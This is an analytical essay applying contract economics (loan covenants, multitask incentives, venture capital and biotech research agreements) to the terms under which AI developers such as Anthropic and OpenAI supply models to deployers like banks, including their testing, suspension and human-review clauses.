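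In the lending model, the lender gets excessive rights because the borrower knows things the lender doesn't, and that information matters only because the borrower's gain is the lender's loss. The uncertainty both sides share at signing, about whether conditions will be good or bad, does not cause the excessive rights. In AI contracts, Anthropic and the bank may both be unsure what a new model can do, but only the bank knows how its staff will respond when the assistant starts giving odd answers.

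Gârleanu and Zwiebel say their argument can apply to other contracts under two conditions. The contract must be unable to specify some future action but able to assign the right to decide on it, and one side must know more about how that action will affect each of them. A contract for access to a frontier model seems to meet both conditions. Gârleanu and Zwiebel mention home mortgages and fixed-price building contracts as other cases in which the less informed side starts with strong rights and gives some up.

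In the model, borrowers reveal something about themselves through the terms they offer. This fits Anthropic's standard terms less well. A bank that accepts them reveals nothing about itself, because careless banks accept the same terms. The mechanism could operate where customers negotiate or choose between services with different levels of monitoring.

The developer also has private information about how the model did in tests, so the same reasoning would give the bank strong rights, such as access to detailed results or a veto over changes to the model. But Anthropic's standard terms supply Claude "as is". The fact that Anthropic writes those terms explains this better than the difference in information does.

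An older line of theory reaches the opposite conclusion. It gives control to the party whose early investments matter most, so that the other party cannot later exploit its dependence. A bank might invest less in building an assistant around one model if the supplier could switch the model off at will. This argument supports notice periods and a right to object to a suspension. Gârleanu and Zwiebel acknowledge that the theory would give strong rights to borrowers, whereas they are trying to explain why lenders have them.

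In *Information and Control in Ventures and Alliances*, Dessein distinguishes between having control and using it. In his model, entrepreneurs hand over formal control to signal that their goals match the investor's. Investors get more formal control when entrepreneurs know more than they do, when the venture is more uncertain, and when the conflict of interest is greater, and less when the entrepreneur has more resources. But investors interfere less as the information gap grows. If AI contracts work similarly, comparing the wording of clauses will not be enough to separate the effects of uncertainty and conflict, since both make the wording tighter. Records of which rights developers use, and against whom, would also help to separate them.

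### Duties that are easy to measure

Besides setting out who decides, a contract can reward or penalise the deployer's safety work. It then matters which parts of that work the developer can measure.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss the debate over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while critics expect them to spend more time on the narrow skills tested and less on curiosity, writing and speaking. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the critics can be right, and that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when part of the job can be measured well and workers respond strongly to money.

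The key assumption is that tasks compete for the same attention. If an hour costs a worker the same whichever task it goes to, a higher reward for one task makes every hour on the others more expensive. Rewards also impose risk when the measurement is noisy. For a single measured task, the two sides' combined benefit is

B − C − ½ra²v,

where B is the value of the work, C is the cost of the effort, r is the worker's dislike of risk, a is the reward per unit of measured performance, and v is the variance of the measurement error. Doubling the reward quadruples the cost of the risk.

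If Anthropic fined the bank for every complaint it failed to answer within a day, the bank would answer complaints quickly. But it might do so by reassigning the employee who used to read unusual conversations and notice, for example, that customers in arrears were misunderstanding the assistant's advice. The covenant would look tight and the bank would pass every check, but the product would be less safe.

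Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that employers can instead restrict activities that compete with the work, and should do so most when the main job is hard to measure. A salesperson on commission can be free to run personal errands during the day because the commission already rewards selling, but a bureaucrat on a fixed wage should have less freedom. By the same logic, a developer that cannot tell careful deployers from careless ones has reason to forbid a whole category of use, and could allow more to a deployer whose safety work it can observe. Broad prohibitions might then reflect how little the developer can observe about its customers rather than doubts about the model.

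Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that each task should be one person's responsibility, with the easily measured tasks going to one worker and the rest to another. This somewhat resembles the proposal from Weidinger and colleagues that developers should test capabilities and deployers should test products in the setting where they are used. But Holmstrom and Milgrom describe an employer dividing work between two employees, whereas a developer divides it between itself and its customer, and so is tempted to keep the cheaper tasks.

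Assigning safety duties clearly matters more because many companies may contribute to one product. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) warns that splitting development between organisations makes it unclear who is responsible, and that poor communication lets a flaw in one company's model update spread to the products built on that model.

### A weak safety rule can backfire

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) applies this kind of theory to AI. In its game, a developer builds a general model and a specialist adapts it for a particular market, as many deployers do. A regulator first announces minimum safety levels. The two companies then agree how to share revenue, the developer does some safety work, and the specialist adds more. Either company can walk away, and then neither earns anything.

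In the simplest version, safety is the only thing that customers pay for. The cost of safety work rises with the square of the amount, so each extra improvement costs more than the last. The companies cannot make enforceable promises to each other about how much they will do. With equal costs and an equal share of revenue,

developer's profit = ½ × final safety − (developer's safety work)²

deployer's profit = ½ × final safety − (deployer's safety work)²

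and final safety is the sum of the two companies' work.

Without regulation, each company contributes 0.25 to safety, because further improvement would cost it more than it would bring in. Final safety is 0.5, and each company earns 0.1875.

The regulator then requires the deployer, but not the developer, to reach a final safety level of 0.49. The product was already safer than that, but the rule lets the developer do nothing and leave the deployer to supply the whole 0.49. The deployer still makes a tiny profit of 0.0049, so it stays. The developer earns 0.245 for no work, and the product is less safe than it was without the rule.

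The revenue share stays fixed here, whereas in the calculation by Laufer and colleagues the companies bargain over it after hearing the rule. The developer ends up with about 88% of revenue and does some of the work, the deployer earns nothing, and safety again falls to 0.49.

The drop is only 0.01 because the required level is close to the old one. With an equal split, the developer prefers to do nothing at any required level between 0.375 and 0.5, so safety would fall by almost a quarter if the required level were 0.38. Above 0.5, the developer has to contribute, because a deployer left to do all the work would make a loss and walk away.

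Laufer and colleagues prove that every game of this type has some weak rule that backfires, as long as both companies get a share of revenue. When the developer's share is large, a wider range of rules backfires and safety falls further. A rule set at or above the unregulated level of safety cannot backfire. They also simulated nearly 50,000 games in which companies invest in performance as well as safety, and again found that weak rules aimed mostly at the deployer could reduce safety.

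Rules for both companies can produce much better results. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the deployer must bring the total to 1, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25. Both would prefer this to having no rules, but they can't achieve it by informal agreement. Once the developer has reached 0.5, the deployer earns more by adding only 0.25 than the promised 0.5. The developer would then earn 0.125, less than it earned originally, so it won't do the extra work. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may help explain why companies sometimes ask for regulation.

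An enforceable contract could have the same effect. If each company could sue the other for falling short, both would have reason to accept demanding evaluation duties. The contract would be tight even if there were no uncertainty about the model and no outsider were in danger. The companies' conflict is over who pays for safety work that benefits both. But a court would have to be able to check the work, so the parts that are hardest to measure are the most likely to be left out of the contract.

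The formulas also cover a case that Laufer and colleagues do not analyse, in which the developer alone writes the deployer's duty. With revenue still split equally, the developer would require a final level of 1.125, do 0.375 itself and leave the other two thirds, 0.75, to the deployer, which would earn no profit. The product would be safer than under either of the rules above. Bargaining power could produce strict covenants in this way even if the developer understood its model perfectly. A deployer that could use another supplier would refuse these terms, so competition would limit how much the developer could demand.

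### Who bears the cost of harm

More recent theory again includes the cost of accidents. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), one provider offers a model to several competing firms. The provider invests in safety, then each firm adds its own safety investment and decides how much to produce. Only the firms bear the costs of harm. The stated reason is that it is difficult to hold a provider responsible when it does not fully control how firms further train and deploy the model. The provider still has a reason to invest, because safety work can raise its profits.

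A developer in that position would never use the intervention right in the illustration above, since it would have nothing to lose from a disaster. That assumption seems too strong for a well-known developer, which has a reputation to protect and could face negligence suits from injured outsiders. Still, a contract can give a developer sweeping powers that it has no incentive to use.

Deployers have a similar problem with checking their products. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) points out that one deployer's checks produce precedents, tools and safety knowledge that help everyone else, while that deployer pays the full cost. It therefore checks too little. It checks even less as its share of the social cost falls, and stops entirely when that share reaches zero. The deployer in the illustration bears a tenth of the social cost. Strict liability, compulsory insurance and required audit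 trails can all make a deployer willing to check more.

That suggests monitoring covenants can be useful even to a developer that trusts its deployers. A developer with thousands of customers can learn from a failure at one and warn the others, so it would want incident reports from a deployer whose interests matched its own.

However, the developer also has a financial reason not to suspend a deployer. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) notes that providers supply the computing power for fine-tuning as well as the model, and earn money from it. A deployer that keeps customising its product pays the developer more, so the developer loses more revenue by suspending it.

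### Telling the explanations apart

Bargaining power and competition could shape covenants even if uncertainty and conflicting interests did not. A developer that writes its own standard terms may reserve every power that has no drawback for it, and a large customer may then negotiate some of them away. Rival developers may offer looser terms to win business. In lending, *Are Bond Covenants Priced?* finds that covenant use varies with the lender's identity as well as the borrower's prospects.

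These explanations are hard to separate when a company releases a new model. The most capable model is the least understood and the most likely to carry legal duties for systemic risk. It also usually has the fewest close substitutes, which gives the developer more bargaining power. Strict terms for such a model, like Anthropic's 2026 retention rules for Covered Models, are consistent with all of these explanations.

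Comparisons that change one thing at a time are more useful. If a rival releases an equally capable model, competition rises, but nobody learns much more about the existing model. If terms differ between two customers using the same model, uncertainty about the model cannot be the reason. Researchers have made some comparisons of this kind with loans, where many more contracts are open to study. The table lists what to look for.

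| Explanation | Where terms should be tightest | What should loosen them | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared uncertainty about the model | Testing and reporting duties for new models, whoever the customer is | Experience and good test results | Equally strict duties for old, well-understood models |
| The deployer knows more about its own use | Services where the developer sees little of the traffic | Disclosure by the deployer, often followed by a waiver | Equally strict terms where the developer sees everything |
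| Conflict of interest | Deployers that gain most from use and bear least of the harm | A larger share of the losses for the deployer, if it can pay | The same terms for careful and reckless deployers, even after negotiation |
| Uncertainty and conflict together | Discretionary suspension rights over new models used by deployers with little to lose | A fall in either the uncertainty or the conflict | Strict suspension rights where both are low |
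| Legal duties of the developer | Models and uses that a statute covers | Repeal or delay of the statute | Tightening with no link to legal dates or thresholds |
| Bargaining power | Small customers with no alternative | A large or valuable customer | Large customers accepting the same terms as small ones |
| Competition between developers | Models without a close substitute | A comparable model from a rival | Terms that stay strict after rivals catch up |

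## Evidence from loans, venture capital and research alliances

Public companies in the United States must disclose their important contracts to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market. Partly for this reason, researchers can read hundreds or thousands of loan and research agreements that companies negotiated, whereas for AI models they mostly have standard terms. But companies don't choose between strict and loose contracts at random, so a study can separate the effects of uncertainty from those of conflict of interest only if it finds contracts that differ in one of them and in little else.

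### Strictness as the chance of a breach

How tight a loan contract is depends on how likely the borrower is to breach its covenants. A loan with one limit the borrower might cross next month is tighter than a loan with five limits it will never come near. Counting covenants, as an index built by Bradley and Roberts (2004) does, is the simplest way to measure tightness, but it does not capture this difference.

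Murfin (2011), in *The Supply-Side Determinants of Loan Contract Strictness*, which the *Journal of Finance* published in 2012, instead measures strictness as the chance that the borrower will soon break at least one financial covenant. For a single covenant that sets a minimum for some financial ratio, the formula is

strictness = 1 − Φ((r − m)/σ),

where r is the ratio at the start of the loan, m is the minimum the contract allows, and σ is the standard deviation of the ratio's change over a quarter. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a distance in standard deviations into a probability.

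Suppose a company's yearly earnings are 30% of its debt, and its loan requires at least 20%. If the standard deviation is 5 percentage points, the limit is two standard deviations away and the chance of a breach is about 2.3%. If the business becomes twice as volatile, the same limit is only one standard deviation away, and the chance rises to about 16%. The clause is unchanged, but the lender is now seven times as likely to gain control through it. (Murfin works with logarithms of the ratios, which makes the arithmetic messier but doesn't alter the idea.)

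A second covenant makes a loan contract stricter only if the borrower can breach it without breaching the first. If two covenants are unrelated and each has a 2.3% chance of breach, the chance of breaching at least one is about 4.5%. If the financial ratios they restrict always move together, that chance stays at 2.3%.

Murfin calculated the strictness of 2,642 loan contracts from DealScan, a commercial database with loans from 1984 to 2008. This measure predicted which borrowers later broke their covenants, while the number of covenants did not. For the median loan, the chance of a breach was about 17.5% a quarter, or roughly 54% a year if quarters are independent. The yearly figure is probably too high, because the formula assumes that shocks are normally distributed and that the borrower does nothing to avoid a breach.

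For AI contracts, this means that the number of clauses in a developer's terms may be a poor measure of how much those terms constrain anyone. If a new model behaves less predictably than the old one, a deployer may also break the same clause more often, so uncertainty can make a contract more restrictive without any change to its text.

### Why some borrowers get stricter loans

Riskier companies get stricter covenants on average. Murfin cites Billett, King and Mauer (2007) and Demiroglu and James, among others, for this finding, and he finds the same pattern across credit ratings in his own data.

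Tighter covenants for riskier borrowers could reflect either uncertainty or a conflict of interest. A lender is less sure what will happen to a risky company, and the owners of a company close to default have more to gain from a gamble at the lender's expense, which is the conflict Smith and Warner described. Strict covenants could also signal a safe borrower, since a company with favourable private information may accept them to prove it, as Demiroglu and James (2010) discuss.

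Murfin avoided some of this problem by looking at the lender. He compared loans to the same company at different times and found that it got a stricter contract when its bank had recently suffered defaults on other loans, even when the defaulting companies were in different industries and regions. About 2.7 extra defaults at the bank tightened the contract as much as a downgrade of the borrower's own credit rating would have. For a borrower with a very loose contract, a slightly smaller increase in defaults raised the chance of a breach in the first year from almost zero to 5%.

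Defaults may cluster in bad times, when every bank becomes stricter. To check whether this explained the link between a bank's defaults and its stricter contracts, Murfin replaced each borrower's bank with a randomly chosen rival active in the same year, and repeated this 500 times. The rival's defaults appeared to tighten the contract in only 6% of the runs, about what chance would produce. Banks with less capital also wrote stricter contracts, but the effect of defaults remained after he accounted for capital.

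His preferred explanation is that defaults make a bank doubt its own ability to pick good borrowers, so it asks for more power to step in later. Defaults on loans less than a year old, which best reflect the bank's current staff and methods, had a larger effect than defaults on loans more than five years old. That difference was only weakly significant, so the explanation has weaker support than the basic result.

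If Murfin is right, this is fairly good evidence for the bank's uncertainty about the borrower, since the borrower's temptation to gamble has not grown but the bank trusts its own judgement less. This differs from the uncertainty that both sides share about a new product, and the bank would care much less about it if the two had the same interests. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a developer that failed to spot one dangerous customer and then tightened its terms for everybody.

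The effect also depended on the borrower's bargaining power. For companies that relied on a few banks, a typical increase in the bank's defaults had nearly the same effect as a two-notch downgrade. Companies that could sell short-term debt directly to investors were much less affected. *Do Banks Compete on Non-Price Terms?* notes that most research on lender competition concerns interest rates, with Murfin's work a notable exception, so there is little evidence on how far borrowers can get looser covenants by paying more.

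Changes in loan contracts over time also suggest that competition affects how strict they are. By Murfin's measure, average strictness peaked around the Russian financial crisis of 1998 and fell considerably between 2003 and 2007, when credit was easy and many lenders dropped financial covenants. After the 2008 crisis, lenders went back to limits that even a modest deterioration would breach. Lenders were competing for the same business in the good years, though they may also have felt surer of their borrowers. Conflicts between borrowers and lenders probably didn't change enough to explain these swings in strictness.

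### What a breach allows the lender to do

When a borrower breaks a covenant, its lender can demand immediate repayment. The lender can use that threat to obtain a fee, collateral or a shorter loan.

Murfin summarises several studies of what happens after a company breaches a loan covenant. Chava and Roberts (2008) found that a breach reduces the company's investment by roughly 1% of its capital. Roberts and Sufi (2009) found that it reduces annual borrowing by about 2.5% of assets. Others, including Nini, Smith and Sufi (2009), found that lenders gain influence over how the company is run. Covenants therefore change behaviour, at least where the lender can detect a breach from the company's accounts and has something valuable to withhold.

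Covenants also help a lender decide which borrowers to review. *Monetary Policy Exposure of Banks and Loan Contracting* (2020) points out that a bank with less money to lend can save effort by reviewing only the borrowers that have broken a covenant, which are often the ones it most wants to lend less to. Stricter contracts give the bank more chances to renegotiate.

A developer with thousands of deployers must likewise decide where to look. But in the banking case, enforcement can also depend on the lender's own circumstances. A developer short of computing power might suspend rule-breakers it had tolerated a month earlier, and an outsider could easily mistake this for a safety decision.

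### Venture capital and the risks investors write down

Kaplan and Strömberg (2004), in *Characteristics, Contracts, and Actions*, come closest to testing uncertainty and conflict of interest side by side. They studied venture capital (VC) firms, which buy stakes in young companies and often take seats on their boards. Eleven American VC firms gave them the contracts for 67 investments made between 1987 and 1999, and the internal memos in which partners described each deal's strengths and risks.

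The memos are useful because they record what the investors were actually worried about. Earlier studies mostly had to guess from a company's age, size or industry. Kaplan and Strömberg sorted the worries into groups:

- Internal risks concern things the founder probably knows more about or controls, such as the quality of management or how hard the business is to monitor. One memo called a chief executive a "rather difficult person".
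- External risks are about equally uncertain for both sides. They include the size of the market, competition and whether customers will want the product.
- Execution risks concern whether the technology or the business strategy can be made to work.

Internal risk is a reasonable stand-in for conflict of interest and private information, and external risk is a reasonable one for shared uncertainty. Investors worried about management in 61% of the deals, competition in 40% and market size in 31%.

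Internal and external risk were both associated with more investor control of the board. In the simplest regression, the coefficients were 3.1 for internal risk and 2.5 for external risk, each with a standard error of about 1. Each kind of risk was measured as the share of possible types that a memo mentioned, out of five internal types and four external ones. Dividing the coefficients by five and four gives about 0.6 in both cases, so one more worry about the founder was associated with almost the same increase in investor control as one more worry about the market.

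The other terms differed more. The table gives the effect of one additional risk in a memo, calculated from the simplest regression for each term.

| Contract term | One more internal risk | One more external risk |
|---|---|---|
| Investor majority on the board | More likely | More likely, by a similar amount |
| Share of the founder's equity that depends on performance targets | About 7 percentage points higher | About 4 percentage points higher |
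| Share of the funding that depends on milestones | About 12 percentage points higher | No clear effect |
| Time until the next funding round | No clear effect | About 2 months shorter |
| Investor's right to demand repayment | No clear effect | More likely |

Investors who worried about the founder held back money until the company met its milestones. Investors who worried about the market made shorter commitments and kept a way out. (Execution risk mainly led them to tie the founder's shares to staying with the company.)

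This suggests a better test for AI contracts than how strict they are. If developers are mainly responding to shared uncertainty about a model, they should favour short contracts and easy exits for new and trusted customers alike. If they are mainly worried about deployers, they should make access depend on what each deployer does, such as passing a safety review before reaching more users.

The study is weaker as evidence that uncertainty matters on its own. Every deal in it involves an investor and a founder with different interests, so none had uncertainty without conflicting interests. Uncertainty can also make a conflict worse. If sales are poor in a market of unknown size, the investor can't easily tell bad luck from bad management. Kaplan and Strömberg themselves think external risk leads to more control because it makes monitoring difficult. That fits the earlier numerical illustration,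 in which the developer's right to stop use had value only when there were both uncertainty and conflicting interests.

They can more confidently reject the alternative explanation that contracts exist mainly to protect cautious founders from risk. Contracts with that purpose would tie a founder's rewards less closely to performance when the market was unpredictable, but the actual contracts tied them more closely.

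The sample is small, and it isn't random because Kaplan and Strömberg approached VC firms they already knew. Memos that mentioned more internal risks also tended to mention more external ones, which makes their effects harder to separate. Longer memos also mentioned more internal risks, so some investors may just have written down more of their worries. The same firms wrote the memos and negotiated the contracts, so a partner could have described the risks to justify the terms he wanted.

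Investors with more board control were also more likely to have replaced or recruited managers before investing, or to expect to do so afterwards. The evidence doesn't cover what they later did, but it suggests that they acquired control rights intending to use them.

### When a contract cannot name the work

Biotechnology offers another way to distinguish between the explanations. A large pharmaceutical company often pays a small biotechnology company to look for a drug. The small company's scientists may have other projects, other partners and academic ambitions, and can quietly spend the money on those.

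*Contractibility and the Design of Research Agreements* (Lerner and Malmendier 2008, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2010) examines what the pharmaceutical company can do about it. The contract can list the experiments if the parties already have a specific drug candidate, but otherwise it's hard to say which work belongs to the project. In that case, Lerner and Malmendier's solution is to give the company the right to end the project for any reason, with broad rights to the resulting discoveries if it ends.

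In an example with invented numbers, faithful research produces a drug worth 100 to the pharmaceutical company and side discoveries worth 20 to the researchers. Diverted research produces a drug worth 40 and side discoveries worth 50. Ending the project halves the drug's value because the company has to find another partner. Side discoveries are worth a fifth as much to the company as to the researchers.

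Without a safeguard, the researchers divert the money because they prefer 50 to 20. Now suppose the company must pay them 15 if the project continues, but can end the project without paying and take the side discoveries.

| | Company's value if it continues | Company's value if it ends the project |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful research | 100 − 15 = 85 | 50 + 4 = 54 |
| Diverted research | 40 − 15 = 25 | 20 + 10 = 30 |

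The company ends the project only if the researchers have diverted the money. The researchers get 20 + 15 = 35 for faithful work and nothing if they divert the money, so they do the work. But the company has to pay 15 to make its threat believable. If it could list the experiments in the contract, it would keep the full 100, so it should use the termination right only where it can't describe the work well enough in the contract.

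Lerner and Malmendier tested this on 580 agreements signed between 1980 and 2001. Of these, 97% allowed some kind of termination, and about 39% gave the financing company a termination right that Lerner and Malmendier counted as unconditional. Only 11% combined that right with broad rights to the discoveries. The combination appeared in 15% of agreements without a specific drug candidate and in 9% of the others. After adjusting for other features of the agreements, they found that the odds of the combination were about twice as high when there was no candidate.

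They also checked that the conflict of interest was real. The typical research company had signed four other research agreements in the previous three years. Its patents cited about twice as many academic articles and similar sources as its partner's, which suggests a stronger interest in science for its own sake.

Uncertainty was harder to rule out as an explanation, since a project without a drug candidate is also less likely to go as planned. Lerner and Malmendier tested for it in several ways. The result held when they excluded diagnostic and veterinary products, which involve less scientific and regulatory uncertainty, and looked only at drugs for people. It was no stronger for research companies with less reputable financial backers, though the abilities of such companies would be harder to judge. Clauses that allowed termination after specific events, such as a bankruptcy, were no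 more common when there was no drug candidate.

Some of these tests are less convincing. Even among projects to develop drugs for people, those without a candidate are usually at an earlier stage and so more uncertain, and an investor who can't foresee what will go wrong has little use for a list of specific events. The most persuasive result is that the right to terminate, by itself, was no more common when there was no candidate. An investor who only wanted a way out of an uncertain project would need that right but not the researchers' side discoveries. Taking the discoveries makes much more sense as a punishment for diverting the money.

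The study therefore supports conflict of interest as the explanation when the contract can't name the forbidden behaviour. The evidence comes from about 64 agreements with the full combination, mostly from companies large enough to file their contracts publicly. The study also compares different projects rather than following one project as it changes.

It also applies only partly to AI. The researchers' loss of their discoveries has no real counterpart in the bank's contract with Anthropic. If Anthropic cuts off access, the bank keeps its instructions, help pages and customers, and can try another developer's model. The time and expense of switching have to serve as the penalty, so a bank that can switch in a weekend has much less to fear from suspension than one that has built its whole service around Claude.

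Lerner and Malmendier's definition of "unconditional" is closer to AI practice. They include termination for breach, because the company that ends the agreement can act at once, and the other side must go to court to show that the termination was wrong. Similarly, Anthropic can suspend the bank if it reasonably believes that a user has broken the rules, which leaves the bank to object after the service has stopped.

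### Promises that nobody checks

Robinson and Stuart (2007), in *Financial Contracting in Biotech Strategic Alliances*, looked more closely at a narrower group of 125 contracts, all for early-stage research at small biotechnology companies. Staged investment was ubiquitous, but the contracts handled conflicts of interest in different ways.

The design can't show that uncertainty explains the staging and conflict explains the rest. Every project was at an early stage, so there were no low-uncertainty contracts to compare with, and staging also protects the investor against a partner who wastes the money.

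In 81 of the 126 contracts covered by Robinson and Stuart's draft (2002), the financing company bought shares in its research partner. It was more likely to do so when the work was harder to define. Owning shares can reduce a conflict of interest, because the investor benefits if the researchers' other projects succeed. It would not necessarily help with AI, since a developer that owned part of a deployer would also share its profits from risky uses and so have less reason to stop them.

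Many of the contracts also contained promises that were hard or impossible to verify. Some required a certain number of hours of work on particular tasks, and others required the pharmaceutical company to pursue the alliance's drugs as vigorously as its own. People in the industry told Robinson and Stuart that there were no explicit mechanisms for monitoring this. Robinson and Stuart infer that the companies relied on their continuing relationship and the hope of future business.

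Such a promise can still be useful between two companies that expect to work together for years. It is less useful between a developer and a start-up that pays by card and may soon close. A strict evaluation duty in that start-up's contract may have no practical effect if nobody asks for the results.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Loan covenants often have numerical limits, which make Murfin's calculation possible. A contract for an AI model could have them too. It might let the developer suspend an assistant if more than a certain share of its conversations triggered a misuse warning. The bank could then calculate its chance of a breach from the usual rate of warnings and how much that rate varied. Anthropic's standard terms instead make suspension depend on what Anthropic reasonably believes. The bank can't calculate its chance of suspension from these terms, because that chance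 depends on how much evidence Anthropic wants before it acts, and Anthropic could start requiring less without changing the contract.

The comparison with AI contracts fails because Anthropic makes the same standard offer to everyone. A pharmaceutical company can dictate a strict contract to one partner and a loose one to another, and researchers can learn from the difference. People also object that AI contracts are take-it-or-leave-it offers, whereas companies negotiate loans. That difference is smaller than it looks. Lerner and Malmendier's model also assumes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, because many research companies compete for a few sources of money.

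Venture capital also differs from model deployment in who pays whom. A venture capitalist who refuses to fund the next round keeps the money, and the founder has to ask for it again. A developer that suspends a deployer loses a paying customer, and if it does nothing, access continues. The findings from venture capital may therefore overstate how readily a developer would use its control. A developer could copy staged funding by granting access for three months at a time and requiring a new safety review before each renewal.

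Contracts between suppliers and their customers would be a closer match. *Beyond Financial Intermediation*, a 2025 paper, examines whether these contracts contain fewer covenants when both companies borrow from the same lender. The reasoning is that suppliers and customers often can't reliably monitor each other, while a lender already collects frequent, detailed information and may monitor them better. A cloud intermediary is in a somewhat similar position between developer and deployer, since AWS carries the traffic that Anthropic usually can't see. But a cloud company earns money from every request, including harmful ones, whereas a lender loses money if either borrower fails, so the cloud company's monitoring is a doubtful substitute for the developer's own.

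The biggest difference between loan covenants and AI usage rules is who bears the loss when they are broken. A bank that ignores a broken covenant risks its own money, so its leniency is at least weak evidence that it thinks the danger is small. If a developer ignores a broken usage rule, the loss may fall on someone like the woman who lost $40,000 to a phishing email. The developer's leniency could therefore mean that it thinks the danger is small, or only that it expects others to bear the loss.

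## What current model contracts require of each side

Anthropic's standard contract with business customers rarely changes. When ConductAtlas captured it in October 2026, it was still the June 17, 2025 version. The usage policy, which is part of that contract, changes more often. ConductAtlas dates the newest edition to November 12, 2026. Anthropic can therefore give customers new duties by updating the policy, without amending the main document.

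The bank could also have bought its model from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. The current edition of OpenAI's main business contract, the Services Agreement, took effect on January 1, 2026, according to ConductAtlas. The previous edition, from May 2025, has detailed clauses on testing, end users and suspension. At least one clause, which lets a customer leave after OpenAI cuts back the service, has the same wording in the 2026 edition, as quoted by ConductAtlas, but others may have changed. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), which override the agreement where the two conflict, date from November 13, 2026.

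### Testing the model and the product

Neither company promises the bank that its model has passed or would pass a safety test. Anthropic expressly disclaims any warranty that outputs are accurate, complete or error-free. OpenAI promises slightly more in its May 2025 agreement, warranting that its services will match their documentation "in all material respects". If the documentation described a content filter and the filter didn't work, the bank might have a claim.

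The scope of that warranty depends on what counts as documentation. An older, undated edition of OpenAI's *Business Terms* included anything OpenAI provided to the customer or made public, and a lawyer could have tried to argue that this covered a system card. The May 2025 agreement uses a defined term instead.

The one kind of test result the bank can get from OpenAI is an independent auditor's report on OpenAI's security controls, which it may request once a year. The report would help the bank judge whether OpenAI protects its data, but not how often the model gives a customer harmful advice.

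Both developers promise even less for beta services. OpenAI's agreement states that these services have not gone through the same security measures and audits as the rest, and that customers use them at their own risk. Anthropic limits its liability for a beta service to no more than $1,000. The developers mostly respond to the uncertainty about beta services by disclaiming responsibility. If shared uncertainty were the main reason for strict covenants, one would expect these services to carry extra duties to test and report.

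The deployer's testing duty is broad but vague. OpenAI makes its customers "solely responsible" for evaluating outputs, much as Anthropic does. Neither contract sets a number of tests, a pass mark or a duty to keep the results. Anthropic's clause also requires customers to evaluate an output before using or sharing it. This works for an employee who reads a draft letter before posting it, but the bank's assistant sends its answers straight to customers. The bank can therefore only test a sample in advance, and the clause sets no sample size.

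A clause that both sides could check might look like this:

> Before launch, and within 14 days after any change of model, Customer will run 500 test conversations about its fees and accounts. A reviewer who did not build the product will grade them. Customer will not offer the product to the public if more than five contain a materially wrong answer. Customer will keep the conversations and grades for 12 months and supply them within ten business days of a request.

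These invented numbers illustrate what a verifiable duty can achieve. An assistant that gives a materially wrong answer in 0.5% of conversations would pass the test about 96% of the time, while one that does so in 2% would pass about 7% of the time. If the bank skipped the test, it would have no records to supply, so Anthropic could prove a breach without knowing anything about the assistant.

Under the clause, the bank would work hard on questions about fees and might neglect everything else, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts. The clause would also be useless for a company that sells a tool for novelists. A developer that uses the same contract for every customer can hardly avoid being vague about testing, unless it writes separate rules for particular uses.

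### Decisions that need a qualified person

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* lists eleven high-risk areas in which AI use can seriously affect someone's life: law, medicine, personal finance, credit, insurance, housing, employment, education, access to healthcare, public benefits, and legal status and adjudication. If a business uses Claude to advise or decide about an individual in one of these areas, someone with the authority to change the recommendation must "meaningfully review" it first. The reviewer needs relevant training or experience, and a licence if the law requires one for the work. The business must also tell the individual clearly that AI helped to produce the advice or decision, though it doesn't have to name Claude.

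The bank's assistant could unintentionally give advice that the policy covers. An explanation of how overdraft fees work is general information, which the policy exempts. But if a customer in arrears asks whether the bank may take money from her savings to pay her card debt, an answer applied to her circumstances is probably advice on her legal rights, and a qualified person would have to review it before she saw it. The bank therefore has to build a system that recognises such questions and passes them to staff.

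Setting the limit on a credit line is a high-risk use, unless the model only applies a fixed formula and makes no judgement about the individual. The review rule applies if Claude reads a customer's bank statements and picks the limit, but not if the bank's existing formula sets the limit and Claude only enters it into the system.

Some favourable decisions are exempt from human review. An insurer can let Claude approve and pay a claim in full, where the law permits, but a qualified person must review a refusal or a partial payment. The other exemptions are for approving medical care that a clinician has ordered, eligibility for healthcare programmes, and public benefits. Loan approvals are not exempt, perhaps because a loan that someone can't repay harms the borrower too.

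The policy now also covers equipment that could injure someone when Claude controls it and no human approves each action. A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. Limits on speed, force, temperature or dose must come from the equipment or a separate controller, not the model. If the equipment loses its connection to Anthropic's service, it must stop or hold a safe state. An inspector can test this by unplugging the network cable, so it is much easier to verify than a duty to evaluate outputs.

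Anthropic has changed which businesses its high-risk requirements cover. In 2025, it said they applied to consumer-facing model outputs, not to dealings between businesses. The November 2026 policy applies them to anyone who uses the products for a listed recommendation, including an employer that screens job applicants internally. The requirements now depend on whether the output advises or decides about a particular person.

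The list overlaps heavily with the EU AI Act's high-risk systems. The contract requires human review of hiring tools more than a year before the Act's duties for them begin. Anthropic is also stricter in places. The Act lets police use high-risk law enforcement systems under conditions, but Anthropic's general policy forbids any use of Claude to make or suggest decisions in law enforcement or criminal justice. Anthropic reserves the right to agree different restrictions with some government customers.

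OpenAI has comparable rules but spreads them over several documents. The October 2025 *Usage Policies* forbid customers from automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review, or giving tailored legal or medical advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. The service terms add rules for particular products. A hospital using ChatGPT for Healthcare must always verify the output and may not use the product to analyse medical images. OpenAI describes its financial services as informational only and tells customers to exercise independent judgement before relying on them.

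For features that act on a customer's behalf, OpenAI requires oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences". That includes setting limits and reviewing what the agent does and sends. Requiring more oversight when the stakes are higher is sensible, but the customer has to guess how much review OpenAI would consider enough.

### A reward for testing

A developer can also leave testing optional and reward customers who do it. The best-known example is Microsoft's Customer Copyright Commitment, under which Microsoft promises to defend customers, and pay any judgment, if a copyright owner sues them over what its AI services produce. Microsoft extended the promise to its Azure OpenAI Service in late 2023, with conditions for companies that build their own products on the models.

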